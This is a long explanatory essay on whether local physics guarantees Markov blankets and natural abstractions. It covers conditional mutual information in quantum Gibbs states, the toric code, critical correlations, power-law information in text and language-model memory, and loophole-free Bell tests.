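Two independent regions can become dependent given a third variable. Suppose two people toss fair coins and a referee records only whether the results match. The results have no mutual information. But anyone who reads the referee's note can work out one result from the other, so the conditional mutual information given the note is one bit. Fast decay of correlations therefore doesn't guarantee screening off.

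In classical equilibrium, screening off is easy to prove. Suppose a region B lies between A and C, so that no interaction joins A directly to C. The energy is then a sum of one part that depends on A and B and another that depends on B and C. The probability is proportional to

e^(−bE(A,B)) e^(−bE(B,C)),

and once B is known, this is a factor for A times a factor for C. They are exactly independent given B. If only neighbours interact, B can be a single layer, and this works at every temperature, including those at which correlations fade slowly.

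The quantum proof fails because the two parts of the energy may not commute, and e^(X+Y) is then generally not equal to e^X e^Y. Physicists instead ask how large the conditional mutual information is,

I(A;C|B) = S(AB) + S(BC) − S(B) − S(ABC).

When the conditional mutual information between A and C given B is zero, someone who has lost C can recreate it, with all its correlations with A, by acting on B alone. A short correlation length doesn't guarantee this in quantum systems either. *Clustering of conditional mutual information for quantum Gibbs states* (2019) gives the example of the *cluster state*, an entangled state of many spins.

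Kato and Brandão made the first major advance for rows of spins. They proved that, at any positive temperature, the conditional mutual information shrinks towards zero as B gets longer, though more slowly than exponentially. According to *Belavkin-Staszewski Quantum Markov Chains* (2025), later work proved exponential decay. For grids of any dimension, the 2019 paper reports exponential decay above a threshold temperature, and *Clustering of conditional mutual information and quantum Markov structure at arbitrary temperatures* (2024) examines decay at all temperatures.

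Chen and Rouzé then proved exponential decay at any positive temperature in *Quantum Gibbs states are locally Markovian* (2025). If A is the smaller region, with |A| sites, and C is a distance d away, their bound is roughly

I(A;C|B) ≤ r|A||C| e^(m|A| − ld),

where r, m and l depend on the temperature and on how many interactions each site has. The term m|A| makes this much weaker for large regions. A cubic centimetre of a solid contains about 6 × 10²² atoms, spaced about a quarter of a nanometre apart. If m and l were equal, the bound would become useful only when B was more than 6 × 10²² atoms thick, which is over three times the distance from the Sun to Neptune.

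*Improved estimate of local Markovianity for quantum Gibbs states* (Yang, 2026) replaces the volume in the exponent with the size of one region's boundary. (Yang credits the AI model GPT-6 Astra Pro with finding the result.) The cube has about 10¹⁶ atoms on its surface, so the required thickness falls to about 2,400 kilometres under the same assumption about the constants.

These distances reflect what physicists can prove, and real shields are probably far thinner. At room temperature, the positions of heavy atoms behave almost classically, so a few layers of atoms may well be enough for most purposes. *High-temperature Gibbs states are uniformly Markovian and trivial* (2026) also proves exponential decay for sufficiently hot quantum systems. But there seems to be no general theorem that a thin quantum blanket shields a large object at every temperature.

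### The toric code

The *toric code* is a well-known model in which local measurements at distant places are completely uncorrelated but screening off can still fail. Each link of a square grid has a two-level particle, whose state represents whether the link carries a piece of string. One set of energy terms is lowest when an even number of strings meet at every site, so the strings form closed loops. Another set makes the ground state an equal superposition of all the loop patterns. The system is local because each term involves only four neighbouring particles, and gapped because violating a term raises the energy by a fixed amount.

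Suppose we cut a wide ring of the grid into four arcs. Let A and C be opposite arcs, and let B be the two arcs that separate them within the ring. A closed curve runs around the ring through all four arcs. Every loop of string crosses this curve an even number of times, so the total number of crossings is even. The number in A is equally likely to be odd or even, and knowing which doesn't help us predict the number in C. But if we also know the number in B, we can work out whether the number in C is odd or even, so A and C behave like the two coins and B like the referee's note.

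This accounts for one bit of conditional mutual information, and a second kind of measurement on the same particles gives another. *Topological Entanglement Entropy of Fracton Stabilizer Codes* (2017) gives a rule that confirms the total. A region's entropy in bits is the length of its boundary minus one for each separate boundary curve. AB and BC each have one boundary curve, B has two because it is in two pieces, and the whole ring has an inner and an outer one. The lengths cancel, which leaves

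I(A;C|B) = −1 − 1 + 2 + 2 = 2 bits.

Making the ring larger or wider doesn't reduce this. *Physical proof of the topological entanglement entropy inequality* (2024) proves a lower bound for a class of such systems, equal to the logarithm of the number of types of particle-like excitation. The toric code has four types, counting the absence of any excitation as one, so the bound is again two bits.

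The example doesn't show that Markov blankets fail in general, because B doesn't fully separate A from C. Paths between them can run through the hole in the ring or through the grid outside it. If we add the hole to B, then B becomes one piece, the region as a whole has only one boundary curve, and the same rule gives −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. A complete ring also screens off its inside from everything outside it in this ground state. The toric code shows that gaps in a blanket can matter even when correlations are short. But the failure amounts to two bits however large the system is, so it would do very little harm to a summary.

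### From a boundary to a few numbers

Even a complete blanket with an area law can be far too large to serve as a low-dimensional summary. The cubic centimetre from the earlier example has 10¹⁶ surface atoms. If it sits in the middle of a larger block at room temperature, and each surface atom interacts with the outside with a strength of about kT, the thermal bound allows the cube to share about 3 × 10¹⁶ bits with the rest of the block. That is far less than the roughly 10²³ bits needed to describe all the atoms, but far more than is needed to specify a temperature and a pressure.

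These bits are far too many for a small summary, and nearly all of them concern atoms close to the boundary. Suppose the shared information falls by a factor of e for each nanometre of separation. A second cube about 38 nanometres away would then share less than one bit with the first, and at a micrometre there would be practically nothing to summarise.

The summary is the temperature, which the theorems assume the observer already knows. Suppose instead that two distant cubes are in equilibrium with each other, and an observer knows their common temperature only to within ten degrees. In principle, the observer could work out the temperature to about a billionth of a degree from the energy of either cube, so the cubes share roughly 33 bits of information, all about the temperature. The temperature is then an approximate natural latent, as in Wentworth and Lorell's gas. Once the observer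 knows it, the cubes are almost independent because correlations decay quickly.

This is probably the most useful way that fast decay supports the abstraction argument, although it does not seem to be stated this way in either literature. However, the thermal theorems apply only to matter in equilibrium. The pigments in a painting would eventually mix if they were free to reach equilibrium, and a cat reaches equilibrium with its surroundings only long after it dies.

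## When do correlations fade slowly?

Correlations can fade slowly even when only neighbours interact, as in the two-dimensional Ising model. Its spins sit on a square grid, and the energy is lower when neighbours match. The spins are mostly aligned below a *critical temperature* and disordered above it. At the critical temperature, the coupling between neighbours divided by kT is about 0.44.

In Ising models with nearest-neighbour interactions, correlations decay exponentially with distance except at the critical point. Aizenman and Duminil-Copin completed the proof in *The truncated correlations of the Ising model in any dimension decay exponentially* (2015). When the spins are aligned, the result applies to the correlation left after subtracting the effect of their common direction. At the critical temperature in two dimensions, the correlation between spins r sites apart is proportional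 to r^(−1/4) (*Conformal invariance of lattice models*, 2011).

Between r = 10 and r = 1,000, the critical correlation falls by a factor of about 3.2. Over the same range, a correlation that decays exponentially with a correlation length of 10 sites falls by a factor of e⁹⁹, or about 10⁴³.

But the interactions are just as local as before, and a ring of spins one site thick still exactly screens off the spins inside it from those outside. The only difference is that there is no longer a distance beyond which one can ignore a region.

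Large blocks show this more clearly than single spins. Suppose two square blocks are L sites wide and their centres are D sites apart. The covariance between their total spins is a sum over L⁴ pairs of spins about D apart, so it is proportional to L⁴D^(−1/4). The variance of each total is a sum over L⁴ pairs within one block, typically about L apart, so it is proportional to L⁴L^(−1/4). Dividing one by the other gives a correlation of about

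(L/D)^(1/4).

The correlation between two blocks depends only on the ratio of their size to the distance between them. Two blocks ten widths apart have a correlation of about 0.45, whether they are a hundred sites wide or a million. If the correlation length were 10 sites, blocks a hundred sites wide and ten widths apart would have a correlation below 10⁻³⁰.

Slowly fading correlations are not necessarily bad for natural abstraction. A summary is useful at a distance only if some information gets there, and in the magnet with short correlations almost none does. Whether natural abstraction works depends on how many numbers it takes to hold the information that survives.

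### Which quantities survive

Physicists answer this with *renormalization*, a method of describing a system in coarser and coarser terms. For example, a physicist might group the spins into 3 × 3 blocks, replace each block with a single spin that points the way most spins in the block do, and find an energy function that gives these block spins the right probabilities. They can then repeat the step on the smaller grid. Near the critical point, most differences between microscopic energy functions shrink with each repetition. Physicists call those that grow *relevant*.

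The Ising model has only two relevant differences, the distance from the critical temperature and an outside magnetic field. At 1% above the critical temperature, the correlation length is about 57 sites. After one step this becomes 19 blocks, which matches a magnet about 3% above the critical temperature, so the difference has tripled. The total spin of a critical block is typically about L^(15/8), the square root of the variance given above, so each step multiplies the field's pull on a block by 3^(15/8), or about 7.8.

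Two numbers are therefore enough to describe how many different magnets behave at large scales near their critical points. However, these numbers describe the material, and the abstraction argument requires a summary of what a particular region is doing at a particular time. The useful quantities for that summary are the *relevant operators*, which here are the spin and the energy of a small patch. Correlations between the energies of two patches fall as 1/r², where r is the distance between them. From r = 10 to r = 1,000, energy correlations fall by a factor of 10,000, while spin correlations fall by a factor of 3.2. A distant observer therefore learns mainly about a block's total spin.

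This resembles the multipole expansion because each feature of a block fades at its own rate, although the comparison is an inference. An observer close to the block would again need many more numbers.

In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) divide a system into a block and its environment. They define the variables worth keeping as the function of the block that has the most mutual information with the environment. They train a neural network to find this function because there are usually too many possible states to calculate it directly. Their criterion is very close to Wentworth's idea of information that matters far away.

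Their definition is related to the *information bottleneck*, a method that compresses one variable while keeping as much information as possible about another. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) explains that later work formally connected what counts as relevant in renormalization to what counts as relevant in the information bottleneck. Koch-Janusz, Ringel and two co-authors study that connection in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020).

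These methods find the best summary of a block for a given size. The size has to be limited, because otherwise the best summary would be the block itself, so the methods don't guarantee that a small summary is good enough. The evidence for that comes from the physics of each system, such as how much faster energy correlations fade than spin correlations.

### Slow decay without tuning

Exact criticality is rare because it takes careful tuning. If the sites of the two-dimensional magnet were a quarter of a nanometre apart, its temperature would have to be within about one part in 70 million of the critical value for the correlation length to reach one centimetre. An object on a shelf is very unlikely to be that close to a critical point by accident.

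But some systems have power-law correlations over a range of conditions, which *Influence of Generic Scale Invariance on Classical and Quantum Phase Transitions* calls *generic scale invariance*. One cause is a *broken continuous symmetry*. In some magnets, the spins can point in any direction and align even though no direction has a lower energy than the others. Turning all the spins together takes no energy, and turning them gradually over a long distance takes very little. These gradual twists are therefore common, and in three dimensions they produce correlations that fall only as 1/r, where r is the distance between spins.

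A crystal has a similar symmetry because its energy is the same wherever it sits. In a three-dimensional grid of masses joined by springs, the correlation between the displacements of two atoms also falls as 1/r. The average displacements of two blocks ten block widths apart have a correlation of about 0.05, whatever the size of the blocks.

The location of the whole crystal is even more important, because the correlation it creates doesn't fade at all from one end to the other. Someone who knows exactly where one corner of a table is and how it is turned knows roughly where the other corners are. Six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, account for nearly all of this dependence. An object's position is one of the best examples for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it is an everyday concept and, since the correlation persists, can be inferred from nearly any large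 part of the object.

Correlations can also fade slowly when a quantity is conserved. An excess of particles in one place can't disappear, so it has to spread out. If the particles diffuse, the excess covers a distance of about √t after a time t, and so a volume of about t^(d/2) in d dimensions. Its density therefore falls as t^(−d/2), which is much slower than exponentially. A simple scaling argument in *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2011) replaces √t with the distance r, which suggests that correlations between different places at the same moment fall as r^(−d). In three dimensions, they would fall by a factor of a million between r = 10 and r = 1,000.

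Systems with short-range interactions normally don't have long-range correlations in equilibrium, but they can when heat or particles flow steadily through them. Until recently, physicists had found few general mechanisms for this that didn't depend on one direction differing from the others, as the direction of a flow does. *Generic long-range correlations in conserved nonequilibrium mixtures* (2026) reports another mechanism in mixtures, including ones whose components have different temperatures. In these mixtures, correlations between two places fade fairly quickly with distance, but correlations among three or more places have a long range. The paper supports the view that long-range correlations are typical out of equilibrium.

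This matters because most things people have concepts for, including cats and weather, are out of equilibrium. Simple descriptions of them can still be useful even though correlations decay slowly. *Steady state thermodynamics* points out that the long-range correlations appear when one compares several places. Pressure, temperature and density at a single place remain well defined, and the correlations don't make them behave unusually.

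### Chains and trees

Text also has correlations that fade slowly, and it is much easier to collect than measurements of every particle in a fluid. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2016) studies which kinds of source can produce such correlations.

They first considered Markov chains with a finite number of symbols. The mutual information between symbols τ places apart falls as λ^(2τ), where λ measures how much of a difference in one symbol survives to the next. (λ is the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities.) For example, a two-symbol source that repeats its last symbol 95% of the time has λ = 0.9. Symbols 1,000 places apart then have a correlation of about 10⁻⁴⁶, the same as in the Gaussian chain with a correlation of 0.9 per step.

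A source with a finite set of hidden states can't produce a power law either. The hidden states form a Markov chain, so the information they share normally decays exponentially with distance, and by the data processing inequality the visible symbols can't share more information than the states that produced them. If the source cycles forever or gets stuck in one part of its state space, the information may level off at a constant instead.

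A tree can. Suppose a grammar replaces one symbol with two, then replaces each of those with two more, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 symbols. Two symbols τ places apart typically have their most recent common ancestor about log₂ τ rounds back, so the path from one up to the ancestor and down to the other has about 2 log₂ τ links. If the correlation is multiplied by λ at each link, it becomes

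λ^(2 log₂ τ) = τ^(−2 log₂(1/λ)).

Correlation decays exponentially with the length of the path through the tree, but that length grows only as the logarithm of the distance along the text, so correlation falls as a power of that distance. When λ is 0.9, symbols 1,000 places apart are about 20 links apart in the tree, and their correlation is 0.12. For symbols a million places apart, it is still about 0.015. Each symbol depends directly only on its parent, so the interaction graph is sparse as long as it includes the ancestors. Leaving them out would link distant symbols directly, just as leaving out the electric field links distant charges directly.

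Lin and Tegmark also measured roughly power-law decay in English and French text, although much of the long-range information seems to come from markup in the Wikipedia sample and poems in the French one. They found that a small recurrent network could only partly reproduce the pattern. Both results are now mainly of historical interest.

Evidence from single sentences also counts against their explanation. Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, tested it on grammatical trees for about a million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and on English Wikipedia and Japanese text. Correlations fell as a power of the distance through the tree, not exponentially. The distance along the sentence grew more slowly than the distance through the tree, although the explanation predicts exponential growth. Separate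 branches also depended on each other in ways that the grammar doesn't allow. The paper leaves open whether trees of paragraphs and chapters explain the correlations across whole texts, because existing collections of texts with that structure marked are too small to test this.

### What two halves of a text share

Correlations between pairs of symbols don't determine how large a summary has to be. In the simple tree grammar, correlations fade slowly, yet one symbol is enough to summarize what the two halves of a text share. The halves descend from the two children of the first symbol and are independent given that symbol. With an alphabet of 27 symbols, they can therefore share at most 4.8 bits, even in a text of a billion symbols.

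Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, make the same point with an even simpler source, which repeats one random word forever. The correlation between words never fades, but the two halves of the text share only the identity of that word. They also construct two families of Gaussian variables whose pairwise correlations fade in the same way. The information shared by the two halves grows as the logarithm of the length in one family and as a power of the length in the other.

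The difference between these kinds of growth matters a lot for abstraction. If a text were a series of tosses of a coin with unknown bias, one could estimate the bias to within about 1/√C after C tosses, and writing down that estimate would take roughly ½ log₂ C bits. One would therefore expect logarithmic growth if each half of a text revealed a fixed number of quantities more and more precisely as the text got longer. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) cites earlier work for the claim that no model with a finite number of parameters can describe the source if the growth follows a power law.

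One-dimensional critical systems in physics have logarithmic growth. Wolfgang Hilberg first proposed a power law for language in 1990, when he reinterpreted an experiment in which Claude Shannon had asked people to guess the next letter of a text. Hilberg's data covered only passages of up to about 100 letters, and researchers could not estimate the information in longer passages well until they could use language models.

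Chen and colleagues measured how much better a large model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, predicts the second half of a passage after reading the first. The average improvement estimates the mutual information between the two halves. In books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia articles, this estimate grew as a power of the passage's length over thousands of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Lufkin and colleagues report exponents from about 0.57 to 0.76. Chen and colleagues think the true values are higher, because even a large model misses some of the dependence between distant passages.

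Lufkin and colleagues used four other models to study longer documents. They measured how many bits per token a model saves each time the available context doubles. If the dependence has the same form at every scale, the saving should fall as C^(−η), where C is the context length, and the information shared by two adjacent passages of length C should grow as C^(1−η). For example, if η is 0.4, each doubling saves about three-quarters as many bits per token as the one before, and the shared information grows as C^0.6. They found this pattern over about three orders of magnitude, with 1−η above 0.5.

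These results depend on the models. Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge that a model's savings may be larger or smaller than the true mutual information. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) adds that hardly anyone has systematically tested a slower alternative, growth as a power of the logarithm. The two kinds of growth could look similar over a limited range of lengths.

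If the power law is right and its exponent is 0.7, a text a hundred times longer has 25 times as much information shared between its halves, but only a quarter as much per word. A good summary of the first half of a long novel can therefore be a small fraction of its length, but longer novels still need longer summaries. In contrast, describing a room full of air takes hardly more digits than describing a litre.

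### What a language model has to remember

A language model can use earlier text only through its stored state. The information that two halves of a text share therefore sets a minimum size for that state, as it did for a summary of the spin glass. Chen and colleagues use the data processing inequality to prove that the information a model can capture is at most proportional to the size of its stored state, plus a small constant. If the shared information grows as L^β with the text's length L, the state must grow at least that fast for the model to capture all of it.

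Transformers, the design behind most large language models, meet this condition automatically because they store numbers for every earlier token. Recurrent networks and *state space models* such as Mamba compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) applies the same inequality to storing facts. For example, a state of a million bits can hold at most about 64,000 words chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000.

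A state of fixed size would be enough if language were a simple enough source. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (2026) shows that for a known hidden Markov source in which every transition is possible, the memory needed to answer questions about the future to a given accuracy doesn't grow with the time horizon. This is because small errors in the stored state fade.

Chen and colleagues compared transformers with Mamba models on book passages of 4,096 tokens. A transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million did about equally well near the beginning of the passages, but the transformer did better later on. A 355-million-parameter transformer started out worse than a Mamba model more than twice its size and caught up by the end. This is what the theory predicts, although the models are small by current standards and differ in other ways besides memory.

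The statistics of text also seem to affect how much models gain from more training data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the rate of improvement from measurements of how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and its predictions closely matched experiments with transformers on two collections of text.

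The memory requirement applies to a model that has to capture everything one half of a text reveals about the other, down to the choice of words. A reader who only wants to know how a novel ends can ignore most of that detail. Chen and colleagues caution that Mamba isn't necessarily a worse design, because it needs less computation on long texts, and a larger Mamba model can be more efficient in practice than a smaller transformer.

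## Can a shared cause account for entangled outcomes?

In the tree grammar, distant symbols are correlated because they have a common ancestor, and they are independent given that ancestor. Similarly, ice cream sales and sunburn rise together because the sun causes both. This reasoning follows *Reichenbach's principle*, which *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models* (Allen, Barrett and colleagues, 2016) divides into two parts. The qualitative part is that every correlation has a causal explanation. The quantitative part is that if two things are correlated only because of shared causes, they are independent given a complete description of those causes. The abstraction argument needs the quantitative part because the variables on either side of a Markov blanket must be independent given the blanket.

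Entangled particles are the best-known challenge to it. Suppose a source sends one particle of a pair to Alice and the other to Bob, who are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. Alice chooses one of two measurements, x = 0 or x = 1, and gets an outcome a, which is +1 or −1. Bob chooses y and gets b. Let L be everything in their shared past that could affect the outcomes, including any instructions that the particles carry. The classical graph picture predicts that

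P(a,b|x,y,L) = P(a|x,L) · P(b|y,L).

In other words, L screens off Alice's outcome from Bob's, although each outcome can also depend on that person's own choice and on local noise.

If Alice and Bob always make the same measurement and always get opposite outcomes, it's easy to find an L that accounts for them. The source could randomly assign +1 to one particle and −1 to the other. Finding an L becomes difficult only when Alice and Bob choose between different measurements.

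### The limit on a shared cause

In 1964, the physicist John Bell proved that no such L can reproduce all the predictions of quantum theory. Physicists often use a later version of his argument, due to Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt (CHSH). Write E(x,y) for the average of the product ab when Alice chooses x and Bob chooses y, and define

S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1).

For a given L, let A₀ and A₁ be Alice's average outcomes for her two measurements, and let B₀ and B₁ be Bob's. Because the probabilities factorise, the average of the product is the product of the averages. The sum for that L is therefore

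A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

A₀ and A₁ lie between −1 and 1, so this is at most |B₀ + B₁| + |B₀ − B₁|. That equals twice the larger of |B₀| and |B₁|, which is at most 2. Averaging over L can't raise the result, so S ≤ 2.

The averaging step also assumes *free choice*, which means L has the same distribution whichever measurements Alice and Bob choose. Otherwise each of the four averages could come from a different mix of instructions, and S could be larger.

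Quantum theory predicts a larger value for a pair of electrons in the *singlet* state. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1, and if Alice's and Bob's directions differ by an angle θ, the average product is −cos θ. Suppose Alice measures at 0° or 90°, and Bob at 225° or 135°. Three of the four pairs of directions are 135° apart, so each has an average product of +1/√2. The pair for x = y = 1 is 45° apart, so its average product is −1/√2, which is subtracted in S. S is therefore 4/√2 = 2√2, or about 2.83.

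The same result can be described as a game. A referee sends Alice and Bob a random bit each, and each answers +1 or −1 without knowing the other's bit. They win if their answers match, except when both bits are 1, in which case the answers must differ. Their chance of winning is

½ + S/8.

Alice and Bob can win at most 75% of the time with only a shared cause, for example by always answering +1. No set of fixed answers does better, because if Alice's first answer matches both of Bob's, and her second matches Bob's first, then her second must also match Bob's second. If they share an entangled pair, they can win about 85% of the time.

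Winning every round would make S equal to 4. Even then, Alice couldn't send Bob a message if each answer looked random on its own. The rule against signalling is therefore much weaker than screening off.

### Testing it

Stuart Freedman and John Clauser first observed a violation of a Bell inequality in 1972, but early experiments left *loopholes*. *Addressing Local Realism through Bell Tests at Colliders* (2025) defines a loophole as a class of shared-cause models that an experiment doesn't exclude. If the two sides are too close together or the measurements are too slow, a signal carrying one side's setting could reach the other before it produces an outcome. If the detectors miss many particles, the ones they detect may be more strongly correlated than the whole set.

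Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes at once. They used one electron in a diamond chip at each of two laboratories in Delft. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with its spin, and the two photons met at a third laboratory roughly halfway between. A particular pattern of detections there signalled that the two electrons had become entangled. Only about one attempt in 160 million succeeded, but every success counted as a trial, so lost photons couldn't bias the sample. Choosing and making each measurement took about 4.2 microseconds, just less than light needs to travel between the electrons. The random choices of measurement also happened too late to influence the signal that the electrons were entangled.

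In *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits* (2023), Storz, Schär and colleagues in Zurich used much larger objects. Each side had an electrical circuit that behaves as a two-level quantum system, and a 30-metre aluminium tube carried microwave photons between them. The team cooled the whole tube to within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero. They had about 109 nanoseconds to choose and complete both measurements, and finished with two nanoseconds to spare.

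| | Delft, electron spins | Zurich, superconducting circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,280 m | 33 m |
| Trials | 245 | 1,048,576 |
| S | 2.42 ± 0.20 | 2.0747 ± 0.0033 |
| Share of rounds won | 80% | 75.9% |
| Wins above the 75% limit | about 13 | about 9,800 |
| p-value | 0.039 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁸ |

The p-value is the probability that a shared-cause model would produce a violation at least as large as the one observed. Delft's violation was larger than Zurich's, but it was modest evidence on its own because the experiment ran only 245 trials in 220 hours. The Zurich result is much stronger statistical evidence, even though the players win less than one extra round in a hundred.

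Two teams, led by Marissa Giustina and Lynden Shalm, used photons to test a different inequality from the Delft group's. They published violations within three months of the first Delft result, according to the Delft group's report on a second run, *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016). *Loophole-Free Bell Tests and the Falsification of Local Realism* (2018) counts both among the first loophole-free tests. *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof and the results* (2026) adds a fourth test, which a Munich group carried out with entangled atoms and published in 2017. It's hard to see how one flaw in the equipment could explain violations in diamonds, photons, atoms and circuits.

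Physicists are still testing less obvious loopholes. *Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints* (2026) reports a photon experiment designed to avoid the loophole that can arise when researchers keep only some of the detected pairs. *Test of the essential collapse-locality loophole* (Agüero, Bourdieu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the possibility that an outcome becomes definite later than experimenters assume, perhaps late enough for a signal to arrive from the other side. The Zurich equipment has also become a more general tool. *A Modular Cryogenic Link for Microwave Quantum Communication* (Schär, Storz and colleagues, 2026) describes versions 5, 10 and 30 metres long, the longest of which takes about six and a half days to cool.

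Free choice is harder to test. For the Big Bell Test on 30 November 2016, about 100,000 volunteers supplied the choices for 13 experiments on five continents (*The road of quantum entanglement* (2026)). But no experiment can completely rule out the possibility that something in the distant past determined both the volunteers' choices and the particles' instructions.

### What could give way

If the experiments are right, at least one assumption behind the inequality is false. Physicists disagree about which.

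One option is that the hidden variables influence each other across space. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, particles always have definite positions, and the quantum state guides them. A measurement on one side can immediately affect the outcome on the other. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, explain that relativistic versions of the theory need a preferred frame of reference to fix which measurement comes first, and that no experiment can detect this frame. They also cite work by Jean-Daniel Bancal and colleagues on influences that travel faster than light but at a finite speed. If the violations disappeared beyond the reach of these influences, people could use the influences to send faster-than-light signals.

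The many-worlds interpretation instead drops the assumption that each measurement has a single outcome. On this view, every possible result occurs, each in a different branch of the world. The derivation of S ≤ 2 then doesn't apply, because it treats a and b as definite values that exist before Alice and Bob compare notes. Supporters argue that no influence has to travel between Alice and Bob.

*Superdeterminism* gives up free choice by supposing that a common cause correlates L with the settings, so the particles carry instructions suited to the measurements people are about to make. Retrocausal theories get a similar effect by letting the choice of measurement influence L in the past.

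Wood and Spekkens explain that the entangled quantum state itself can't be the shared cause in a classical graph. The source prepares the same state in every trial, so the state is a constant, and a constant can't make two variables correlated. If L is just the state, and the probabilities factorise given L, the outcomes should be independent. Bell's theorem therefore matters even to people who don't believe in hidden variables.

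### Fine-tuned graphs

Wood and Spekkens objected that hidden influences, superdeterminism and many retrocausal theories all require fine-tuning. Researchers who infer causes from data usually assume that if two variables are independent, the structure of the causal graph makes them so. A graph is *fine-tuned* if it needs special numerical values to hide a connection. For example, suppose Alice's setting reaches Bob's particle, but a hidden coin flip determines whether it is reversed on the way. Bob sees no trace of her choice if the coin is perfectly fair, but with even a slight bias, Alice could send him a message.

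In a Bell experiment, the two measurement settings are independent of each other, and each outcome is independent of the distant setting. Wood and Spekkens show that no classical causal graph can reproduce these three independences and the violation of Bell's inequality without fine-tuning.

1. Without fine-tuning, x can have no arrow to or from y or b, and no hidden common cause with either. The same is true of y with x and a.
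2. An arrow from a to b would carry the effect of x along with it and make x and b correlated. An arrow from b to a would do the same for y and a. The outcomes can therefore be connected only by a hidden common cause.
3. Every remaining graph gives the factorised probabilities from which S ≤ 2 follows, so it can't reproduce the violation.

In *Classical causal models for Bell and Kochen-Specker inequality violations require fine-tuning* (2017), Cavalcanti proves a stronger version. It requires only that there is no signalling and no fine-tuning, and doesn't assume that the settings are independent of each other or of L. *Classical causal models cannot faithfully explain Bell nonlocality or Kochen-Specker contextuality* (2019) extends the result to any number of separated observers.

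A fine-tuned theory can still be true, and sometimes the fine-tuning has an explanation. In Antony Valentini's version of the de Broglie–Bohm theory, particles settle into an equilibrium that hides the influences between them, much as a gas settles into a uniform temperature. But equilibrium is never perfect, so small departures from it could in principle carry faster-than-light signals. Valentini accepts this consequence, though many physicists would not.

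Many common algorithms for learning causal graphs use only information about which variables are independent of each other. Wood and Spekkens applied them to two experiments on entangled systems, one that a shared cause can explain and one that violates the CHSH inequality. Both experiments have the same independences, so the algorithms can't distinguish them. When the algorithms allow hidden variables, they favour an ordinary common cause for both, although no such cause can reproduce the second experiment's probabilities.

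### A quantum system as the common cause

Allen and colleagues keep the graph and replace the variables at its nodes with quantum systems. Suppose a system A is the complete common cause of B and C. Where a classical model has the conditional probability P(b|a), theirs has an operator ρ(B|A) that describes how B depends on A. The condition for a complete common cause is

ρ(BC|A) = ρ(B|A) ρ(C|A).

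This closely resembles the classical formula and reduces to it when all three systems behave like ordinary variables. In a Bell experiment, A can be the entangled pair, with one particle going to each side. The pair then counts as a complete common cause even though no classical description of it makes the outcomes independent.

Allen and colleagues derive the condition by assuming that quantum evolution is fundamentally reversible and that nothing except A influences both B and C. Copying a bit shows how this condition differs from the classical one. When a classical machine makes two copies of a bit, that bit is the complete common cause of both copies. The closest reversible quantum process turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|00⟩ + β|11⟩ by making a second, blank particle interact with the first. The outputs then have one bit of conditional mutual information given the original, so the original is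 not a complete common cause. This is because the blank particle also acts back on the first one and so influences both outputs. If we count the original and the blank together as the cause, the condition holds again.

*Implications of Local Friendliness violation for quantum causality* (2021) describes models of this type as keeping the qualitative part of Reichenbach's principle while replacing the quantitative part. It adds that the models, as they stand, don't solve the measurement problem, the question of how quantum systems come to have definite outcomes. Wood and Spekkens had raised a related concern before Allen and colleagues published their version. If probabilities are degrees of belief, a quantum causal model changes the rules of inference as well as the physics, and someone has to justify the new rules.

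For the abstraction argument, this still seems the most attractive option, because the interaction graph can stay sparse and its edges can stay within light cones. The de Broglie–Bohm theory keeps ordinary variables but adds influences between distant places, so it gives up the dynamical locality that Wentworth relies on. Superdeterminism keeps both ordinary variables and dynamical locality, but it requires experimenters' choices to be correlated with the particles they measure.

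### What fails in the abstraction argument

Wentworth's theorems start from a single joint probability distribution over variables on a classical graph. The recorded settings and outcomes of a Bell experiment have a joint distribution, but there may be none that also includes the outcomes of measurements Alice and Bob could have made but didn't. By *Fine's theorem*, which Cavalcanti uses, a factorised model exists exactly when one joint distribution covers the outcomes of all the possible measurements and gives the right statistics for each pair of measurements that Alice and Bob can make together. No such distribution exists for entangled particles that violate the CHSH inequality.

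Cavalcanti illustrates this with a parable about a seer who shows each of his daughter's suitors three closed boxes. The suitor opens any two and always finds a gem in exactly one of them. The probabilities for each pair are reasonable on their own, but no arrangement of gems in all three boxes could produce them for every pair, since at least two boxes must have the same contents. Measurements on entangled particles also give pairwise probabilities that no joint distribution over all the outcomes could produce, though the mismatch is smaller.

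Therefore, no classical blanket in the past can screen off Alice's outcome from Bob's, unless it includes influences from the distant side or is correlated with their choices. Even a snapshot of every classical variable in the shared past, which is enough in classical physics, would leave a and b dependent. This is an inference, but it follows directly from Bell's theorem and is a counterexample to the claim that local physics guarantees Markov blankets.

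At the settings that give 2√2, the outcomes share only about 0.4 bits of information once the settings are known, even without L. The outcomes in the Delft and Zurich experiments shared less.

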